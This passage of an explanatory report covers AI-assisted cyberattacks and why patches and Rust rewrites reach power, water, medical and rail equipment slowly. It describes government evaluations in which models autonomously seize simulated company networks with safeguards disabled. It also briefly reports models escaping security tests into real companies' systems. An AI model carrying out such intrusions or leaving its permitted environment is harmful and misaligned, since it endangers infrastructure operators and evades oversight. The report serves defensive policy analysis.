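Anthropic's own security researchers doubt that repair alone is enough. In *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, Rohlf (2026) argues that fixing individual flaws "scales poorly", because fixing even a critical flaw gives no information about those that remain. He proposes using AI to work out which code an attacker can reach, then removing or blocking whatever a particular system does not need. For example, a device that uses curl only to download web pages could run a version without the code for sending email.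 Any flaws in that code, including undiscovered ones, would no longer matter on that device.

Rewriting also deals with flaws that nobody has found, but only if they are memory errors. Memory errors made up about two-thirds of the roughly 95 CVEs listed publicly on Anthropic's dashboard on 2 November. One was a buffer overflow in Dnsmasq, the router program that Bradley and Sastry use as an example. Others were in open62541, a C library that industrial machines use to exchange data. The share would probably be lower across all software, since many of the listed projects are written in C or C++.

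The remaining third includes flaws that let attackers bypass a login, forge a certificate or insert commands into a database query. A faithful translation would keep them, so even a fully rewritten program would need repairs.

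## How soon flaws are attacked and how long infrastructure takes to update

Even a correct patch or rewrite can take months or years to reach the equipment in power grids, waterworks, hospitals and railways, and some of that equipment will never receive it. AI is making attacks faster and cheaper, which leaves less time to install updates.

### From publication to first attack

VulnCheck catalogues vulnerabilities for which it has evidence of real attacks. It added 495 in the first half of 2026, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). Attackers were already using 23 per cent of them by the day the CVE was published. The median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

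Google's figure looks far worse than this. *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (Google Cloud, 2026) puts the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at an estimated minus seven days, so attackers started, on average, a week before the patch came out. Google's average for 2018 was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Both figures can be right, because a few zero-days can pull a mean down sharply. Suppose attackers first use one flaw 90 days before its patch, and four others 30 days before, on the day itself, 20 days after and 65 days after. The mean is minus seven days. Without the earliest attack, it is about plus 14. A median is much less sensitive to one extreme case. VulnCheck also counts from the day the CVE is published, whereas Google counts from the day the patch is released.

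The catalogues differ in which flaws they list as exploited. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts 239 exploited flaws for the same six months in which VulnCheck counted 495, and gives CISA's total as 82. CISA lists a flaw only if it has reliable evidence of attacks and defenders can do something about the flaw. Exploitation tends to look faster when measured from CISA's list. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* uses that list and describes the gap between publication and exploitation as days rather than weeks. It also counts 146 newly published serious flaws that attackers used in 2025, twice as many as the year before.

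The fall from 120 to 80 days in VulnCheck's figure does not necessarily mean that attackers are working faster. The number of new CVEs rose by 45 per cent between half-years, which gave attackers a larger pool of recent flaws and would lower the typical age of the ones they use. Garrity's other figures fit this explanation. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, roughly the same as in 2024 and 2025. The share of exploited flaws that were attacked on or before the day of publication shows no clear trend either. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, puts it at 23.6 per cent in 2024 and 29 per cent in 2025, after which it fell back.

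VulnCheck's catalogue grew by 1.4 entries for every 100 new CVEs, so these averages leave out nearly all flaws. Attackers were no more likely to exploit flaws found with AI, and had used 14 out of 1,061, or 1.3 per cent.

A utility needs to know how likely an attack is to come before it has installed the patch. On VulnCheck's figures, an operator that takes 80 days to patch is too late for half of the flaws that attackers end up using, and one that patches on the day of publication is still too late for almost a quarter. Those figures are for the first attack anywhere in the world, so a particular utility will often have longer, and many organisations need that extra time. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026) cites Verizon's findings that 31 per cent of data breaches began with an exploited vulnerability and that the median time to patch had grown from the previous year's 32 days.

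### Tests of AI as an attacker

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI can attempt a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

AISI's other early range simulated a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, as *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes. No model had completed it when Digital Watch published *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both ranges, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

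AISI then built harder cyber ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive research, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models took control of the research network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

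Zorz also reports AISI's caveats. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automatic protection on its computers but no person or AI responding to alarms, who might have noticed an attack that lasted 15 hours. One Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. On the other hand, the range had none of the forgotten old machines that make many real networks easier to enter.

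*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that models get further when they can use more computing power during the attack. Each tenfold increase in computing power brought a similar improvement, with no sign of levelling off. Attackers with few chips should therefore do worse than attackers with many. But if a successful run costs only $168, compute controls would have to be extremely tight to stop one.

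ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, more directly tests models on the kind of attack that memory-safe code is meant to prevent. It gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the C++ engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets towards a full exploit. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported that the best models fully exploited 20 of the 41 on average (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

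Even here, a rewrite in Rust would not remove all the flaws. V8 generates machine code while it runs, and a logical mistake in that code can corrupt memory whatever language the engine is written in. V8's developers cite this as one reason neither Rust nor memory tagging would solve many of their problems.

### AI in real attacks

Reports from real incidents are less dramatic than the tests. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers are combining automated hacking software, originally built for testing defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One such tool was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission. The tools let attackers work faster, more cheaply and more persistently,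 but gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

Most of the models that got out of security tests and into real companies' systems over the summer also used basic means, such as exposed passwords, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In the same article, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers will gain more from AI for now because defenders cannot use it as freely. An attacker loses little if an AI agent breaks something, but a water company that lets an agent change its control system could cut off the water supply.

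Software makers have been publishing patches at record rates. Linux kernel developers fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, but British officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation by early November (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). This fits the rise in AI-assisted attacks, because attackers who reuse old weaknesses do not increase the number of flaws under attack.

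Attacks may also be about to rise. Attackers often exploit flaws months or years after publication, and the models that solved Zero Energy are recent. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The agency making this forecast wants organisations to spend more on security, but it also sees incidents that never become public.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the spread of attack skills

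Safeguards and account bans can restrict a model that stays on its developer's computers, but they do little once the developer publishes the model's weights (its parameters), because anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of two models in 2026, and these models show how quickly the ability can spread.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, released in July, and found it well behind the best US models. On average it reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 28.5 for the US models. On ExploitBench it produced no complete exploit and scored 32.2 per cent overall, while leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

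K3 did, however, complete The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, less than four months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. K3 still trailed the most capable US models, which finished in six or seven attempts out of ten, but an attacker who can try repeatedly does not need a reliable model. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

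Three months later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and described how it had tried to limit the model's hacking skills, which nobody had set out to teach. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced these skills to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

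Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test, which asks a model to write working exploits for recently published vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a hint and up to three attempts. A version trained on the full data solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. K3 had solved 33 per cent, as Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports. (That figure is close to K3's ExploitBench score only by coincidence, since the tests are different.)

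Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But K3.1 Pro still solved well over twice as many tasks as K3, probably because programming skill carries over to writing exploits. The weights became public in November, so people can also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

Moonshot defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro does not extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). The company believes that the model trails closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open models help defenders inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. Open models do help defenders in this way, but a three-month lag is of little use to an operator who needs two years to update a substation.

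The hardware needed to run such a model is modest by the standards of compute controls. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, and K3.1 Pro shares its base. If each parameter takes up half a byte, and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, storing the model requires:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 gigabytes

1,400 ÷ 80 ≈ 18 chips

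An attacker would need somewhat more for working memory, and could rent the chips by the hour. An order for 20 chips would not trigger controls designed to stop someone from training a leading model, which takes many thousands. The 27-month delay estimated earlier would therefore not apply to an attacker who used K3.1 Pro.

Governments could try to restrict the models themselves. In October, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, and restrictions on exporting AI tools that find vulnerabilities. If the final rules covered published weights, they might delay the next release, but they could not undo the release of K3.1 Pro.

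### Why equipment waits for its updates

Operators of operational technology have good reasons to install updates slowly. A faulty update is more dangerous in a pump controller than in an office computer, because it can flood a street or leave a hospital without water. Many operators test each update on spare equipment, then install it during a maintenance window, a planned period when they can safely stop the machinery.

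Rules for the North American power grid give operators of its important parts 35 days to assess a new security patch, then another 35 days to install it or write a plan for reducing the risk without it. Such a plan can postpone installation until the next planned shutdown, and a nuclear reactor typically stops to refuel only every 18 to 24 months.

Water utilities are often too small to do much testing. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most serve fewer than 3,300 people. A town with one or two operators may rely on an outside contractor to update its controllers, or may not update them at all.

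Some medical devices that need updates are implanted in patients. In 2017, the manufacturer Abbott released new firmware, the software built into a device, for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. The update took about three minutes, but each patient had to visit a clinic, and there was a small risk that the pacemaker would malfunction. US regulators do not usually require a new review for a routine security patch, but a complete rewrite of a pacemaker's software would be much harder to describe as routine.

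Railways have taken even longer to fix a known flaw. In 2012, a researcher reported that someone with a radio could send false braking commands to American freight trains. CISA published an advisory about the flaw in 2025, and the industry planned to begin replacing the equipment in 2026. Memory-safe code would not have fixed the flaw, because it was in the design of the radio protocol, which did not properly check who was sending a command.

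These problems get worse as equipment ages. NIST, the US standards agency, puts the typical lifetime of operational technology at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers. Some equipment stays in service for decades, and by then its maker may have gone out of business or lost the tools needed to build the firmware.

The flaws known as URGENT/11 show how long old components can stay unpatched. The security company Armis disclosed them in 2019. They were in networking code that the makers of several operating systems had licensed from a Swedish firm, Interpeak, and several were memory errors that could let an attacker take over a device. Another company, Wind River, had bought Interpeak in 2006, so some manufacturers were using code whose original supplier no longer existed. In December 2020, about 17 months after the disclosure, Armis reported that 97 per cent of the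 affected industrial devices it could see were still unpatched.

Operators can limit attackers' access to an unpatched controller by putting it behind a firewall, blocking the type of message that triggers the flaw or disconnecting it from the internet. These measures are much quicker than a firmware update, and for some old equipment they are the only option. However, the firewall may have memory errors of its own.

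### Moving firmware to Rust

Replacing firmware is harder than replacing an ordinary program because it controls hardware directly. On many small chips, a program switches something on by writing a number to a fixed memory address that is wired to an output. In C, turning on a pump might look like this (the address is invented):

```c
*(volatile uint32_t *)0x40020014 = 1;
```

The word `volatile` tells the compiler that the write has an effect outside the program, so it must not leave it out. Rust can do the same thing, but only in an unsafe block:

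```rust
unsafe {
    core::ptr::write_volatile(0x4002_0014 as *mut u32, 1);
}
```

Rust's compiler cannot check what is at that address. If the number is wrong, the program might open a valve instead. Programmers can confine such lines to small functions, but an AI translator still has to find out what each address does, which may be documented only in a printed manual.

Timing is another difficulty. A sensor can interrupt the program at any moment, and the code that responds often shares data with the code it interrupted. C programmers may rely on knowing that a particular interruption cannot happen at some point in the code. Rust's compiler rejects code that depends on this assumption, so the translator must add a lock or more unsafe code, and a lock can make the controller respond late.

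Rust's standard compiler cannot produce code for some chips. It relies on LLVM, which supports most modern Arm chips but not, for example, the 8051, an 8-bit design from 1980 whose descendants are still in use. Developers are connecting Rust to GCC, an older set of compilers that supports more types of chip. If neither LLVM nor GCC supports a chip, the manufacturer would have to keep the C code or replace the chip, which usually means replacing the controller.

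Before a regulator or customer accepts a safety-critical controller, meaning one that could injure people, an independent assessor usually also checks that its makers followed a safety standard. The assessor needs evidence that the compiler translates source code correctly, because a compiler can introduce mistakes into a correct program. A compiler with this evidence is called a qualified compiler.

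Rust now has some qualified compilers. Ferrocene, from the German company Ferrous Systems, was the first to become widely available. The testing organisation TÜV SÜD qualified it in 2023 under ISO 26262, the standard for cars, and IEC 61508, the standard for industrial safety equipment. Ferrous Systems later added qualification under the standard for medical software. HighTec, another German company, markets a compiler for Infineon chips common in cars as qualified under ISO 26262. Each qualification covers only particular versions and chips, so a manufacturer may find that its own chip is not covered.

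A qualified compiler removes one obstacle, but the assessor still has to examine the new firmware. Safety standards expect engineers to trace each part of the code to a written requirement and each requirement to a test. An AI translation of old C doesn't come with those requirements or tests. The manufacturer would have to write the missing specification of what the controller is supposed to do, and a person would have to sign it.

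Manufacturers can avoid much of this by translating only the most exposed code. In many controllers, that is the parser for network messages, which interacts with little of the hardware and may be separate from the safety functions. If the assessor accepts that separation, the rest of the firmware can stay in C.

### One fix on its way to a substation

Suppose someone finds a new buffer overflow in the industrial library open62541. A manufacturer has built the library into a controller, and a power company has one of these controllers in each of 200 substations. The table follows the fix from the library to the last of them. Most of the durations are illustrative:

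| Step | Months | Total so far | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers write and publish the patch | 0.5 | 0.5 | Anthropic's average for serious open-source flaws |
| The manufacturer finds that its controller is affected and adds the patch | 2 | 2.5 | Illustrative |
| The manufacturer tests the firmware and an assessor reviews the change | 4 | 6.5 | Illustrative |
| The power company assesses the update | 1 | 7.5 | North American limit of 35 days |
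| The power company waits for a maintenance window | 6 | 13.5 | Average wait if windows are a year apart |
| Engineers update four substations a week | 12 | 25.5 | Illustrative |

Given VulnCheck's median of 80 days, about three months into this process attackers are already exploiting half the flaws they will ever exploit, while the manufacturer is still testing. The first substation gets the fix after 13.5 months and the last after more than two years.

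AI could help most with the early steps. If it cut the time for the first three to zero, the total would fall from 25.5 months to 19. Hiring a second crew of engineers would save almost as much, six months. Remote updates could save more, but they require a connection that an attacker might also use, so some operators avoid them.

Attackers' tools would keep improving while the patch was being rolled out. The evaluator METR estimates that AI's software engineering ability has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, and AISI considers its own cyber results consistent with that, according to Help Net Security. If the trend continued, ability would double about six times before every substation had the patch.

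A Rust version of the library would have to go through the same steps, with longer testing, but only once. If researchers find four serious memory errors in the C library over ten years, the power company has to send engineers round its substations four times or leave some of the flaws in place. This argument for rewriting is stronger for infrastructure than for a browser, where each patch takes the user almost no effort. The manufacturer could also put the Rust version into new controllers straight away and let it spread as old ones are replaced, but if controllers last 15 years, only about a third would have been replaced after five.

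### How attackers have entered infrastructure

Memory-safe controllers would not have stopped some of the best-known attacks on infrastructure. Three cases show the range:

| Attack | Way in | Memory error involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, 2021 | A password for an old remote-access account | None known |
| Volt Typhoon, United States, made public in 2023 | Flaws in firewalls and similar devices, then stolen passwords | Yes, probably, in at least one break-in |
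| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Remote-access accounts with no second login check, and default passwords | None confirmed |

Colonial Pipeline carries fuel along the US East Coast. Criminals entered its business network with a leaked password, on an account that needed no second proof of identity, and locked the company's files for ransom. Colonial shut down the pipeline for about five days as a precaution, so the attack stopped the fuel without the attackers needing to reach the pipeline's controllers.

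Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government attributes to China. It has entered networks in the energy, water, transport and communications sectors, apparently so it could disrupt them in a future conflict. In February 2024, US agencies reported that it had stayed inside some of these networks for at least five years. The group often gets in through devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls and routers. In one case it probably used CVE-2022-42475, a buffer overflow in Fortinet firewalls, on a device whose owner had not installed the patch. Once inside, it mostly relied on stolen passwords and tools already on the machines.

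Safe Rust in that firewall would have blocked this way in, but the group has used many others. It also hid its activity behind old home and office routers, which rewritten software would not have reached because their makers had stopped issuing patches.

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. Investigators from CERT Polska, the national response team, found that the affected farms had firewalls that allowed remote access from the internet without multi-factor authentication. The attackers used default passwords to get into some controllers and damage their firmware. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid operator lost its remote connection to them. Some of the firewalls had previously had serious known flaws, so investigators could not rule out that the attackers first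 got in through a software flaw.

Many controllers are also insecure by design. Modbus, an industrial protocol from 1979 that is still common, has no way to check who sent a command. An attacker who can reach a Modbus controller can send it a valid instruction to stop a pump, and the controller would carry it out even if its software had been perfectly rewritten in Rust. For such equipment, restricting who can reach it matters more than rewriting its code.

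The best targets for a rewrite are therefore probably the firewalls and remote-access devices in front of the controllers. They read data from strangers, their makers are large companies that still exist, and operators can update them without stopping a turbine. Garrity found that most makers of such devices had newly exploited flaws in their products in the first half of 2026. But his largest category, with a third of all the exploited flaws, was software for managing websites. Many of these flaws were in add-ons for WordPress, which uses PHP, a language that already manages memory automatically.

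Memory errors may matter more in future attacks than they have in past ones. Attackers have used passwords because doing so was easy. If more companies require a second login check while AI makes exploits easier to develop, memory errors could become the simpler route. Volt Typhoon shows that a well-funded state already exploits memory errors when it helps.

### Rules that could speed replacement

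In the United States, CISA has asked for memory safety but not required it. In its guidance on bad practices in product security, published in October 2024 and updated in January 2025, it asked makers of existing products written in memory-unsafe languages to publish a memory-safety roadmap by 1 January 2026. The roadmap should explain how the maker will remove memory errors, starting with the most exposed code, such as the parts that handle network traffic or encryption. Products whose support will end before 2030 are exempt.

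The guidance is voluntary, so a manufacturer that missed the date faced no penalty. A roadmap is also only a plan, but it could help a water company choose between two suppliers if the company knows to ask for one.

CISA can give orders to federal civilian agencies. A 2026 directive tells them to patch the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days, depending on factors such as evidence of attacks and exposure to the internet, as Garrity explains. Another directive covers edge devices that their makers no longer support, the kind Volt Typhoon used. Neither directive binds private utilities, and the substations in the example could not be patched in three days. But large government customers can push manufacturers to produce patches faster, which helps everyone who buys the same product.

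The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has more force. It covers most products with digital parts sold in the EU, including industrial controllers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027, when the main duties begin, manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, keep a list of each product's software components, and provide security updates for the product's expected life, normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

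The list of components would shorten the second step in the substation example, because the manufacturer would already know which of its controllers contain open62541. The duty to provide updates has a greater effect on the economics of a rewrite, because a manufacturer that has to patch a C library at its own expense for ten or 15 years has a reason to replace it with something that needs fewer patches. However, the law does not mention Rust or require memory-safe languages, and a company can comply by patching its C code promptly. The law also does not require a power company to install the update.

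The Act excludes some critical equipment, including medical devices, cars and certified aircraft equipment, because other EU rules cover it. The reporting duty covers older products, but the main duties apply only to products that go on sale from 11 December 2027 and to older ones that the manufacturer substantially changes. A controller sold in November 2027 and kept for 20 years could run until late 2047 without the Act ever requiring its maker to provide a security update.
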